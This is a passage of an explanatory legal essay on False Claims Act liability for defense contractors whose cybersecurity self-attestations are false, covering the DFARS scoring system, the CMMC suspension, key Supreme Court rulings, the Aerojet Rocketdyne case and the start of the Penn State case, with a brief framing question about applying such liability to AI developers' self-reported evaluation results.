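# False Claims Act liability for misreported contractor cybersecurity, and whether it could police AI developers' evaluation results

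## What defense contractors attest to and how the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act is the main civil statute the United States uses to recover money from people and companies that defraud it. Congress passed it in 1863, when suppliers were selling the Union army defective goods. It now covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. Settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's alert to defense contractors. Most of that money comes from health care cases. Cybersecurity cases are newer and bring in much less. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that since 2022 the government has increasingly used the Act against contractors with weak safeguards.

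Fraud law matters here because defense contractors mostly assess their own cybersecurity. For example, a company that makes missile parts holds drawings that a foreign government would like to have. Its contract requires it to protect them in specified ways, and the company reports to the Defense Department how far it has done so. A report made without an outside check is called a self-attestation. If it is false, the company's main risk is a fraud suit some years later, usually started by an employee.

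AI developers similarly run most of the tests of their own models and report the results themselves. Fraud liability is one possible way to keep those reports honest. How well it would work depends on what exactly a contractor attests to and what somebody has to prove when the attestation is false.

### The duty to protect and the duty to report

The information at stake is controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not classified but that law or policy requires someone to protect. Technical drawings and export-controlled data are typical examples in defense work. Starks mentions Social Security numbers and details that could expose weak points in critical infrastructure.

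The duty comes mainly from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), a rulebook whose clauses are included in defense contracts. The clause requires a contractor to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to secure its systems according to NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard with 110 security requirements. Some requirements are technical, such as encrypting data and keeping logs, while others are as simple as escorting visitors. The contractor writes a system security plan, which describes how it meets each requirement, and a plan of action for those it does not yet meet. It must also include the clause in its contracts with subcontractors that will handle the information.

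The department gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. For some years after that, it did not ask most of them for an assessment score, and companies promised compliance by signing the contract. In November 2020, a new rule required contractors to post a score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a department database that contracting officers consult before they award a contract. In a "basic" assessment, by far the most common kind, the company calculates the score itself. Government assessors examine a small number of companies more closely.

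### How the score works

A company starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much harm the department thinks the gap could do. A 5-point gap could let an intruder take over the network or steal the data, while a 1-point gap has only a limited or indirect effect.

A company can lose up to 5 points on each of 44 requirements, 3 on each of 14 and 1 on each of 51. Those deductions total 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. The remaining requirement, the system security plan, carries no points because without a plan there is nothing to assess and the company cannot produce a score.

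Take an invented machine shop that meets 104 of the 110 requirements.

| Unmet requirement | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | 5 | 105 |
| No scans for known software vulnerabilities | 5 | 100 |
| Encryption in use, but not of a federally validated kind | 3 | 97 |
| Staff accounts with more access than the job needs | 3 | 94 |
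| Screens that do not lock when idle | 1 | 93 |
| No login notice about protected information | 1 | 92 |

The shop meets about 95 percent of the requirements and scores 92. The score depends far more on which requirements a company misses than on how many. A company that misses twenty 1-point requirements scores 90, while one that misses twenty 5-point requirements scores 10, and one that misses twenty-three of them scores below zero.

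Only two requirements, multifactor authentication and encryption, can earn partial credit. If the machine shop turned on multifactor authentication for administrators and remote users but not for everyone else, it would lose 3 points instead of 5 and score 94. Any other half-finished requirement counts as unmet, so an optimistic self-assessor can badly overstate its score without inventing anything. For example, it might count a scanning requirement as met because it has bought the software and plans to install it in the spring. The company also chooses which systems to score, so it can get a high score by leaving out the laptops on which people do the work.

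A contracting officer who looks up a basic assessment sees only the total score, the assessment date, the plan it refers to and the date by which the company expects to reach a score of 110. The company does not submit its reasoning for each deduction.

### CMMC and the suspended outside checks

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because it knew that this system relied on trust. The program sorts contractors into three levels. Level 1 covers companies that hold only routine contract information and requires 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 covers companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which must meet all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. The department can let these companies assess themselves or require an accredited outside assessor, called a C3PAO. Level 3 adds further requirements for the most sensitive programs, and government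 assessors check compliance.

CMMC also requires a named senior company official to affirm in the database, at the time of the assessment and every year afterward, that the company meets the requirements and will continue to meet them. Fuentes and colleagues call these affirmations the government's primary enforcement mechanism and advise executives to take them as seriously as Sarbanes-Oxley certifications of company accounts.

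Under the program, a company can get conditional Level 2 status with a score of at least 88 if it closes the remaining gaps within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, only 1-point requirements may stay open. The machine shop above scores 92, which exceeds the minimum, but it would still fail because it has no multifactor authentication and does not scan for vulnerabilities.

The department planned to phase this in. Phase I, which began in November 2025, relies on self-assessment. Phase II was to start on November 10, 2026, and would have made outside assessment the normal condition for winning contracts that involve controlled unclassified information. On July 13, 2026, the department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) suspended Phase II. The announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were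 driving innovative companies out of defense work. The department kept Phase I's self-assessments and some government-led assessments, and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program.

Phase I therefore applies in December 2026. The task force had produced options but no approved changes by the end of October, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of the reporting. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described those options as short- and medium-term steps. They include clearer marking of protected information, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase II.

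It is unclear whether the department can still require an outside assessment in the meantime. Under Secretary Michael Duffey directed contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) reported. Program managers may still call for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Fuentes and colleagues describe the same order but also write that the department keeps the discretion to make an outside assessment a condition of award, which is hard to reconcile with the order. Duffey's order is more specific, so a company bidding for new work should probably expect to assess itself. A company whose existing contract requires more than a self-assessment remains bound until the contracting officer formally modifies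 that contract.

The date November 9, 2028 also causes confusion, but it was in the rules before the suspension and is unrelated to it. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* explains that until that date, each program office decides whether a contract needs a CMMC level. From November 10, 2028, the CMMC clause goes into every contract in which the company's own systems will handle federal contract information or controlled unclassified information.

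Contractors' complaints about cost bear on how honest their existing attestations are. Fuentes and colleagues cite about $105,000 for an outside assessment. They put the first-year cost of fixing gaps in compliance with NIST SP 800-171 at $148,200 for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one. Small businesses have a reasonable complaint, since the assessment costs them about 70 percent as much as the fixes. For a larger business it is under a fifth. The department's chief information officer told DefenseScoop that its request for industry comments drew over 1,100 responses. According to Hive Systems, internal summaries of 997 of them show many respondents complaining about software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Much of that expense is for security work that their contracts have required for years. A posted score of 110 claims that a contractor meets every requirement.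 If a contractor has had that score in the database since 2021 but cannot afford the requirements in 2026, the score may be false and could expose it to False Claims Act liability.

Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension raises the risk of False Claims Act liability. An outside assessment would have given the company a documented record of its compliance. Without one, the company has to rely on its own score and an executive's signature. Lawyers who sell compliance advice have reason to stress this, but the argument seems right for a careful, honest company. A careless company's risk could instead fall, because the outside assessor who would have found its false score is no longer coming.

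Civilian agencies may soon have a similar system. The council that writes the general federal procurement rules proposed a government-wide rule on controlled unclassified information in January 2025 and revised it on June 23, 2026. A law firm's summary, *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), lists the main duties. Contractors that handle such information for any agency would have to meet Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 (the Defense Department still uses Revision 2) and report incidents within 72 hours. A bidder that does not yet meet every requirement would have to list the missing ones in its proposal, with a plan for meeting them. That list would be another self-attestation. The rule was still pending on October 7, 2026, when Starks reported that procurement lawyers thought it could be issued by the end of the year, and likely no later than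 the end of President Trump's term.

### What makes a false score a false claim

Liability under the main provision of the Act requires a claim, meaning a request for federal money, so posting a false score is not enough by itself. The plaintiff must also show that the claim was false, that the defendant knew it was false, and that the falsehood mattered. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not.

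**Claim.** Each invoice counts as a claim, including a subcontractor's invoice to a prime contractor that will pay it with federal money. Knowingly making a false record or statement that is material to a false claim is a separate violation, and a posted score can be such a statement. If a company wins a contract by lying, for example about its score, courts can also treat the invoices under that contract as false, even if each one lists the hours and parts correctly. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in 1943, in a case about bid rigging by electrical contractors.

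The simplest kind of falsity is an express false certification, in which a company posts a score of 110, or its senior official affirms that it meets the requirements, when it does not. Implied certification is harder. If the company never posted anything and only sent an invoice for engineering work under a contract that contained the security clause, it is less clear whether it has said anything false.

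In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court considered whether a claim for payment can be fraudulent because it omits a violation of the rules. A teenage girl covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents then learned that much of the staff lacked the required licenses and supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular services and numbers for particular types of professional, but had never stated outright that it followed the staffing rules. The Court held unanimously that such a claim can be fraudulent, at least where it makes specific representations about the goods or services and silence about the violation makes those representations misleading half-truths. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether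 a plaintiff must always show both.

The score and the affirmation help the government's lawyers here. Before 2020, they often had to argue about what a contractor's invoice implied. Now they can usually point to a dated score in a database, and increasingly to the name of the person who affirmed it.

Liability under the Act requires knowledge, which includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not need to prove intent to defraud. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness are defenses, but an executive who signs the annual affirmation without asking anyone whether the work is done runs a much greater risk of liability.

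A contractor might argue that it could not have "known" the rules covered certain information, because its contract could reasonably be read to exclude it. Contractors complain, with some justice, that agencies do not always mark controlled unclassified information. One industry source told Starks that many contractors do not know exactly what it is, "despite their best efforts."

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the strongest version of that argument. The plaintiffs said that pharmacy chains had reported inflated "usual and customary" prices to Medicare and Medicaid by ignoring the discounts that many customers got. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies because their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable, whatever they had believed at the time. The Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant thought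 and believed when it submitted the claim, so a reading that a lawyer comes up with afterward does not help a company that believed it was breaking the rule.

Under the ruling, a contractor that sincerely misread an ambiguous marking has a defense, but one whose security manager emailed "we are nowhere near 110" the week before somebody posted a score of 110 has almost none. The ruling also makes insiders more valuable, because they have read such emails.

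**Materiality.** Congress defined a falsehood as material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. In *Escobar*, the Court called this test demanding and explained how to apply it. If the government labeled a requirement a condition of payment, that helps the plaintiff but does not settle the matter. Evidence that the government consistently refuses to pay when it learns of such violations points toward materiality. If the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing that the contractor broke the requirement, that is very strong evidence against materiality. The Court gave the example of a health services contract that requires providers to use American-made staplers. A provider that bills for the services while using foreign staplers has broken the requirement but has not necessarily committed fraud.

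A missing security control could be material, like the therapist's missing license, or immaterial, like the stapler's foreign origin, and surely that depends on the control. A missing login notice seems immaterial, but missing multifactor authentication on a network full of missile drawings does not. Courts first faced the question in a case against the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne.

Contractors have a reasonable argument that cybersecurity compliance does not affect the Defense Department's decisions to pay. The department has known for years that many suppliers fall short and has kept paying them, and in July 2026 it asked industry which controls impose the greatest burden for limited security improvement. A defendant could present all of this to a jury. But *Escobar* gives most weight to what officials knew about the specific violation. Knowing that compliance is uneven across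 the industry is weaker evidence than knowing that this company, which had a score of 110 in the database, actually scored 40. A company that overstated its score also weakens its own argument, because the false score is a large part of why officials did not know. And the department left clause 252.204-7012 fully in force when it suspended the outside checks, which makes it harder to claim that the underlying requirements no longer mattered.

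### What a violation costs

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for each false claim. The Justice Department's 2025 inflation adjustment set that penalty at $14,308 to $28,619. The defendant also pays the whistleblower's reasonable legal fees if the whistleblower wins.

Suppose a contractor lies about its score throughout a $4 million research contract and sends 24 monthly invoices, and the court puts the government's loss at $600,000.

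- Triple damages: 3 × $600,000 = $1,800,000.
- Penalties at the bottom of the range: 24 × $14,308 = $343,392.
- Penalties at the top of the range: 24 × $28,619 = $686,856.
- Total: between $2,143,392 and $2,486,856.

The penalties depend on how many invoices the company submitted. If it had submitted 240 small invoices instead of 24 large ones, the penalties would total about $3.4 million to $6.9 million and far exceed the damages, even though its security would be no worse.

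The $600,000 is the uncertain part of the calculation. The government received its research but not the security it was promised, which has no market price. A defendant will argue that no breach occurred, so the loss was zero and only the penalties apply. The government can answer that it would never have given this company the contract and should recover the whole $4 million, which triples to $12 million before penalties. A measure between these two is the money the contractor saved by not doing the security work, which an accountant can estimate. This wide range gives both sides a strong reason to settle.

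A court may reduce the damages multiple from three to two if the company discloses the violation to the government within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully. The company must disclose before any legal action has begun and without knowing of an investigation.

### How a whistleblower's suit runs

The Justice Department can sue on its own initiative, but it seldom knows what is happening on a contractor's network. Congress therefore lets private people sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. Such a suit is a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself, and the person who files it is the relator. (Whether the Constitution allows this is the question in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*.)

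The relator starts by filing a complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and usually from the defendant. The relator also gives the Justice Department a written account of substantially all the material evidence. The complaint has to describe the fraud in detail, including dates, because federal courts dismiss vague accusations of fraud. This requirement will be hard to meet for an outsider who merely suspects that a company's score is too high, but not for an employee who helped prepare it. Relators also have reason to file quickly, because while one private suit is pending, the Act bars anyone else from bringing another on the same facts.

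The seal lasts 60 days by statute, but judges often extend it for years while the government investigates. Investigators can demand documents, written answers, and testimony. Meanwhile, the company keeps performing its contracts, and the department may keep relying on the score.

The Justice Department then decides whether to intervene, which means taking the lead in the case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone, at their own expense unless the case succeeds. The department can also ask the court to dismiss the suit, or settle it if the judge finds the terms fair, even if the relator objects. Declining to intervene does not mean that the government thinks the claim is false, but it leaves the relator and their lawyers to face a defense contractor, and many suits end at that point.

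If the case brings in money, the relator ordinarily receives 15 to 25 percent of it if the government intervened and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. On the lower total above, $2,143,392, that is about $321,500 to $535,800 with intervention and $535,800 to $643,000 without. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and started the fraud, and a relator criminally convicted for their role in it gets nothing.

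The Act also bars employers from retaliating against people who try to stop violations. Someone who loses a job for doing so can sue for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. That claim belongs to the employee personally and can succeed even if the fraud case fails.

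## Aerojet Rocketdyne and the launch of the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

Aerojet Rocketdyne makes propulsion systems for missiles, satellites and launch vehicles, mostly for the Defense Department and NASA. In October 2015 Brian Markus, who had run its cybersecurity compliance until the company fired him, filed a qui tam suit alleging that Aerojet had won contracts by misleading both agencies about its cybersecurity. The case, *United States ex rel. Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne*, lasted about six and a half years and settled during trial, before the jury reached a verdict. But the judge wrote two detailed opinions on materiality, and while the case was pending the Justice Department launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative.

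### What Markus alleged

In 2014, contractors posted no scores. The defense clause required about 60 security controls that the Defense Department had chosen from a much longer federal catalog, and it did not yet refer to NIST SP 800-171. A contractor that lacked a control could explain to officials why it did not apply or what it used instead. NASA had its own clause, which allowed no alternatives. Without scores, officials relied largely on what a company told them in letters and meetings, and much of the case concerned what Aerojet had written in its letters.

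Markus became Aerojet's senior director for cybersecurity, compliance and controls in June 2014. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum & Order Re: Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2019) gives his account of what followed. He found that the company's systems did not meet the minimum cybersecurity requirements for Defense Department and NASA contracts. He alleged that Aerojet knew this because it had hired an outside firm, Emagined Security, to audit its compliance in 2014, yet kept misstating its compliance to officials. In July 2015 he refused to sign documents saying that the company now complied, called the company's ethics hotline and filed an internal report. Aerojet fired him on September 14, and he sued about six weeks later.

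The Justice Department declined to intervene on June 5, 2018, after taking more than two and a half years to decide. Markus continued the case without it, with a complaint that made six claims.

In May 2019, Judge William Shubb disposed of four of Markus's claims without considering whether anyone had misled the government. He dismissed a conspiracy claim because a company cannot legally conspire with its own employees or a wholly owned subsidiary, and Markus had named no other conspirators. The other three claims concerned Markus's firing and included one for retaliation under the False Claims Act. Shubb sent them to arbitration because Markus had signed an arbitration agreement with Aerojet and did not object. A private arbitrator, rather than a jury, may also decide the retaliation claims of other whistleblowers who signed such agreements.

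That left two fraud claims, one for false certification in Aerojet's invoices and one for promissory fraud, which means winning a contract by lying and then billing under it. The second claim suited Markus's evidence because most of the statements he complained about came before the government awarded the contracts.

### Aerojet's materiality defense

Aerojet asked Judge Shubb to dismiss both fraud claims for lack of materiality. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Shubb had to decide only whether the alleged misstatements could plausibly have influenced the government.

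Aerojet's best argument was that it had written to its government customers that it did not yet comply. Under *Escobar*, their continued payments could count heavily against materiality. Shubb answered that a partial disclosure can itself mislead. Markus alleged that a letter of September 18, 2014, overstated the company's equipment, controls and firewalls. He also alleged that Aerojet left out the status of some required controls and picked the data that made it look good.

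An exhibit that Aerojet had filed helped Markus by showing that the Defense Department had told a contracting officer that it could not waive the rules, even for an urgent contract. The officer could still award the contract, but Aerojet could not process, store or transmit controlled technical information until it fully complied. The department's representative thought, based on Aerojet's disclosure letter, that full compliance would be relatively simple to achieve. An official who knows that a company does not comply still wants to know how far it has to go, and a misleading letter can distort that estimate. This is probably the most useful point in the ruling, because it explains how a company can admit to breaking a rule and still commit fraud by misrepresenting how badly it is breaking it.

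Aerojet also pointed out that both agencies had kept signing contracts with it after the government investigated Markus's allegations. Shubb replied that the misstatements had to matter when the government made or paid the contracts in the lawsuit, and that later contracts might rest on different facts. He also gave no weight to the government's refusal to intervene, because it had declined to intervene in *Escobar* too and the Supreme Court did not mention that as a factor. The Justice Department may turn down a case because it is short of lawyers or because it trusts the relator's lawyers.

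The company then argued that cybersecurity was irrelevant to the purpose of contracts for missile defense and rocket engines. The argument has some intuitive force, since the engines presumably worked, but the judge let the claim proceed. The contracts allegedly required particular security measures before Aerojet could handle certain technical information, and without that information the company might not have been able to do all of the engine work.

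Finally, Aerojet argued that the Defense Department had never expected full technical compliance from the industry, because the department kept amending its rules and issuing guidance to ease the burden on contractors. Shubb said that even if this were true, the extent of a company's compliance could still matter. Aerojet had offered no evidence that the government had paid a company it knew to be as far out of compliance as Aerojet was.

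He also distinguished an earlier, unsuccessful suit against Raytheon. The relator in that case had alleged only general violations of contract provisions that the government had labeled mandatory, while Markus could point to specific statements in a letter.

According to the National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement*, Markus's complaint was the first of its kind to survive a motion to dismiss. Shubb held that Markus had plausibly alleged that Aerojet's noncompliance was material, and added in a footnote that he had no opinion on what Markus would be able to prove. The commentary overstates this holding when it reports that the court ruled the noncompliance material.

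By contrast, Judge Thomas Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a suit against Dell in October 2020 for lack of materiality. In *Adams v. Dell Computer Corporation* (2020), Phillip Adams accused Dell of selling the government hundreds of millions of dollars of computers with undisclosed security vulnerabilities, which Adams called a hardware Trojan. Adams relied on federal technology policies but did not allege that Dell had to comply with them to get paid, as Bloomberg Law's *Dell Defeats False Claims Suit Alleging Hardware Vulnerabilities* (2020) reported. *Cybersecurity and Government Contracting* (2021), a guide from the law firm Covington, quotes Hogan's remark that the policies "do not require defect-free products"; an agency could deal with vulnerabilities as they appeared. In March 2022, Hogan refused to let Adams amend the complaint, according to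 *Dell Secures Dismissal of Qui Tam Action* (2022), a notice from Skadden, which represented Dell.

The suit against Dell was weaker than the one against Aerojet, even though a hidden flaw in thousands of government computers could well be more dangerous than a rocket company's missing firewall. Adams could not tie the flaw to a security requirement that Dell had to meet. Markus could point to a clause in Aerojet's contracts and to letters about how far the company had met it.

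### The October 2021 initiative

On October 6, 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative at the Aspen Institute's Cyber Summit (The Washington Times, 2021). This enforcement policy, which changed no law, committed the Justice Department to using the False Claims Act against contractors and grant recipients over cybersecurity and put the Civil Division's fraud lawyers in charge. It grew out of a review of the department's cyber policies that Monaco had ordered that May.

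The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* names three targets:

- companies that knowingly provide deficient cybersecurity products or services
- companies that knowingly misrepresent their cybersecurity practices
- companies that knowingly violate their duty to monitor and report incidents and breaches

Markus's allegations fit the initiative's second target, and Adams's fit the first. But Adams's suit against Dell failed on materiality, and a relator with a similar complaint would still face that problem.

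Monaco talked most about breaches, saying companies had wrongly believed that it was "less risky to hide a breach than to bring it forward." She also promised to pursue contractors that "fail to follow required cybersecurity standards," which goes further than the Act allows. The three targets are narrower because each requires the company to act knowingly.

The department claimed, among other benefits, that the initiative would make competition fairer for companies that pay for security, which are otherwise at a disadvantage against rivals that do not. Self-attestation makes this problem worse because if two companies bid for a contract and both say they comply, the one that is lying can offer a lower price by skipping the work.

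### The government's brief in the Aerojet case

By then both sides in the Aerojet case had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a claim without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. On October 20, two weeks after Monaco's announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice gave the court its views in *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021). The law firm Linklaters notes in *The DOJ's SOI in Aerojet RocketDyne and the court's summary judgment opinion* that the department still did not intervene. But the department rejected nearly every legal argument Aerojet had made on materiality and damages.

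On disclosure, the department argued that the government's knowledge has to match the actual violation, so officials would have to know which requirements Aerojet was breaking, in what way, to what degree and for how long. Aerojet had written to the Air Force in 2014 that it was "compliant with the majority of the clause's requirements" and had indicated that it was at least partly compliant with all of them. The Emagined audit that year found that Aerojet fully met 5 of 59 controls (about 8 percent), partly met 35 and did not meet 19.

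Aerojet said that dozens of other contractors had also admitted to falling short. The department replied that those contractors' disclosures gave little information about how serious the violations were or how long they had lasted. The record also did not show what those companies were selling or whether the government had paid them in full. A company using this defense therefore needs details about its competitors' security failures and the government's response, and those details will usually be hard to get.

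The brief also disputed Aerojet's account of the rules. Aerojet claimed that the Defense Department had "abandoned" the 2013 clause, and that one of its officials had called it "not possible" to implement. According to the brief, the official had said that contractors could not apply all 263 controls in the federal catalog, which was why the department had picked only 61. The 2015 version of the clause built on many of the same controls. In any case, the brief argued, a requirement can be material to a payment even if the government later changes it.

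The department's most aggressive argument was that even payment with full knowledge does not settle materiality, because the government may keep paying for goods it cannot do without. The department cited a case about supplies for American troops in an active war zone, where the judge gave continued payment less weight for that reason.

This is true, but it is hard on defendants. If officials stop paying, that is evidence of materiality. If they keep paying without full knowledge, their payments are irrelevant to materiality. If they keep paying with full knowledge, the government can say it needed the product. A maker of missile engines could find it nearly impossible to prove a requirement did not matter. The department can fairly answer that, under *Escobar*, payment with knowledge is strong but not conclusive evidence that a requirement is immaterial, but a contractor would have good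 reason to want a limit on the exception for essential goods.

Aerojet argued that the government had suffered no damages because the company had delivered working products. The department said that the government had paid for both rocket engines and a computer system that kept its technical data secure. It compared the case to one about a company that sold the Army brake shoes without doing the required tests. An appeals court had upheld damages in that case because the Army did not get the assurance that comes with tested parts. On this view, the government loses money even if nobody steals any data.

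### Summary judgment in February 2022

Shubb ruled on February 1, 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum and Order Re: Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2022) first narrowed the case from the 18 contracts Markus had listed to seven. Shubb excluded six that dated from after Markus filed suit. Of the other 12, six contained the cybersecurity clauses and one incorporated them through a security form. Markus argued that the remaining five incorporated the clauses through other documents, but he did not produce those documents.

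The evidence about Aerojet's disclosures was mixed. Aerojet had told the Defense Department and NASA several times that it did not comply. Officials had acknowledged this, and some were working with the company on a waiver. But in September 2014 Aerojet sent the Army a table that listed 10 controls as in place and compliant, and it also sent the table to several other agencies. Aerojet did not dispute that the outside audit had found only 5, and employees had used the same number in internal emails. The company did not explain the difference to the court.

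A jury could reasonably have sided with Aerojet on this point. A company that claims 10 of 59 controls is admitting that most of its work is unfinished, and an Army official who accepted 10 might not have objected to 5. The court seems to have counted the Air Force letter among the mailings that included the table, so the Air Force may have read both that Aerojet met most of the requirements and that only 10 controls were fully in place. That could mean the letter misled officials, or that anyone who read the table could see the truth.

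Other evidence was worse for Aerojet. An auditing firm broke into Aerojet's network within four hours and recommended immediate action. An outside firm's 2013 memo described four incidents in which "huge quantities of data" left the network of Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, which later merged with Aerojet's business. Aerojet answered that the attacks came before the merger, when it did not control that network. Shubb noted that the companies later combined their systems, and that the record contained no evidence that anyone had acted on the memo's recommendations or told the agencies about the breaches.

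Shubb then found a genuine factual dispute about each element of promissory fraud. A jury could find that Aerojet acted knowingly, because it knew about the rules and the audits and told the agencies something that conflicted with what it knew. On materiality, the contracts expressly required compliance, and he thought it reasonable to infer that compliance was significant to the government, because an agency that does not know about a contractor's gaps cannot adequately protect its information. The industry argument failed again because it lacked detail about the other contractors. To prove causation, Markus had to show that the government would have acted differently if it had known the truth. Shubb held that a jury could find that the government might have refused the contracts or agreed to them at a different price.

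The false certification claim failed because of timing. Markus based it on a single invoice under a NASA contract from April 2016, months after he had filed suit, and Shubb had already excluded contracts that late. The ruling therefore does not weaken the false certification theory for relators with earlier invoices.

Markus asked for $19,044,039,117 in damages, three times the roughly $6.35 billion the government had paid on all invoices under the contracts. That amount would be right only if everything Aerojet delivered was worthless. Aerojet said the damages were zero, which could be true only if the promised security had no value. Shubb found that the record supported neither figure and left the amount to the jury.

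### The settlement

Shubb scheduled the trial for April 26, 2022, and expected it to last about 15 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Fraud Trial to Begin in April* (2022). Markus and Aerojet settled on the second day of trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* lists Markus's share as $2.61 million. That is 29 percent of the settlement, near the top of the range for cases in which the government does not intervene. The release also states that the claims were only allegations, with no determination of liability.

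The $9 million settlement was less than 0.05% of what Markus had demanded, but he had good reasons to accept it. His damages figure was very optimistic, and a jury that took Aerojet's disclosures seriously could have given him nothing. Aerojet faced a small chance of an enormous verdict and a larger chance of one well above $9 million.

The settlement also meant that no jury decided materiality, that is, whether Aerojet's misstatements, if it made any, mattered to anyone at the Defense Department or NASA. Shubb's rulings established that a contractor cannot end such a case early just by showing that it admitted some noncompliance, or that its competitors were noncompliant too, but they did not settle materiality. In its annual guide to the Act, the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) describes the government's cybersecurity theories as still largely untested in court. The firm adds that the initiative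 enforces cybersecurity requirements "even when contracting agencies themselves do not," which a defendant could point out to a jury.

### After the change of administration

The second Trump administration took office in January 2025 and dropped many of its predecessor's enforcement priorities, but it kept this one. The Justice Department has mostly stopped using the initiative's name, as Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) observed. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* listed cybersecurity among the year's areas of work without mentioning the initiative. By early 2026 the department had settled 15 such cases since October 2021, more than half of them under the new administration, according to Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms 'Significant Upward Trajectory'* (2026).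 (Hogan Lovells counts 16.)

More settlements followed that year. The U.S. Department of Justice announced one with Honeywell Aerospace in September (*Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026), and Starks reported another with the aerospace contractor ILC Dover in November (*Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

Brenna Jenny, the deputy assistant attorney general who oversees False Claims Act enforcement nationwide, described the current policy to a conference of fraud lawyers on January 28, 2026. According to Akin, she said cyber-fraud cases are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations." Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) similarly reports that the department does not aim to punish the victims of breaches.

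Jenny's emphasis differs from Monaco's in 2021, but the two are compatible, because a company that hides a breach it has a duty to report may be misleading the government about its security. The Aerojet case fits Jenny's description well, since the 2013 breaches mattered mainly because Aerojet had allegedly not told its customers about them. The policy is also a sensible reading of the Act. A company that meets every requirement can still lose data to a skilled attacker, and one that ignores most of them can avoid a breach for years by luck. If both report full compliance, only the second has made a false statement. A breach therefore does not prove fraud under this policy, and a company can be liable without one.

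Jenny also expected whistleblower suits to keep increasing. Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026) reports that Jenny stressed a renewed commitment to asking courts to dismiss private suits in appropriate cases. A relator in Markus's position, whose suit the department has declined to join, now has more reason to worry that the department will ask a court to dismiss it.

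## Penn State and Georgia Tech: universities accused of misreporting compliance

Aerojet had described its security to officials mainly in letters. By 2022, when whistleblowers sued Pennsylvania State University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, contractors also had to post an assessment score in a Defense Department database. Both suits concerned what the universities had entered there. There was no known theft of the defense data at issue at either university. According to Report on Research Compliance (2024), a newsletter for university compliance officers, these were the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative's first cases about research awards or contracts.

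### Penn State's completion dates

Matthew Decker was chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory from 2015 to March 2023, and also the university's interim chief information officer for eight months in 2016. He filed his qui tam suit in October 2022. By his account, he had brought his own laboratory up to the required standard but could not get the rest of the university to follow. He alleged that Penn State had entered knowingly false scores and incomplete records in the database to "check the box." He told Report on Research Compliance that he sued because "there was nothing else I could do internally."

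The government settled a narrower set of allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Penn State covers conduct from January 2018 to November 2023 under 15 Defense Department and NASA contracts and subcontracts. Most were subcontracts, including work for Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney. The government alleged that Penn State had not implemented some NIST SP 800-171 requirements and, for some of the contracts, had used an outside cloud provider that did not meet the required federal security baseline.

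More unusually, the government alleged that Penn State knowingly misstated the dates it posted for reaching a score of 110 and then did not pursue its plans to meet the remaining requirements. The agreement does not allege that Penn State inflated its scores, and the university's postings had disclosed since November 2020 that it did not meet every requirement.

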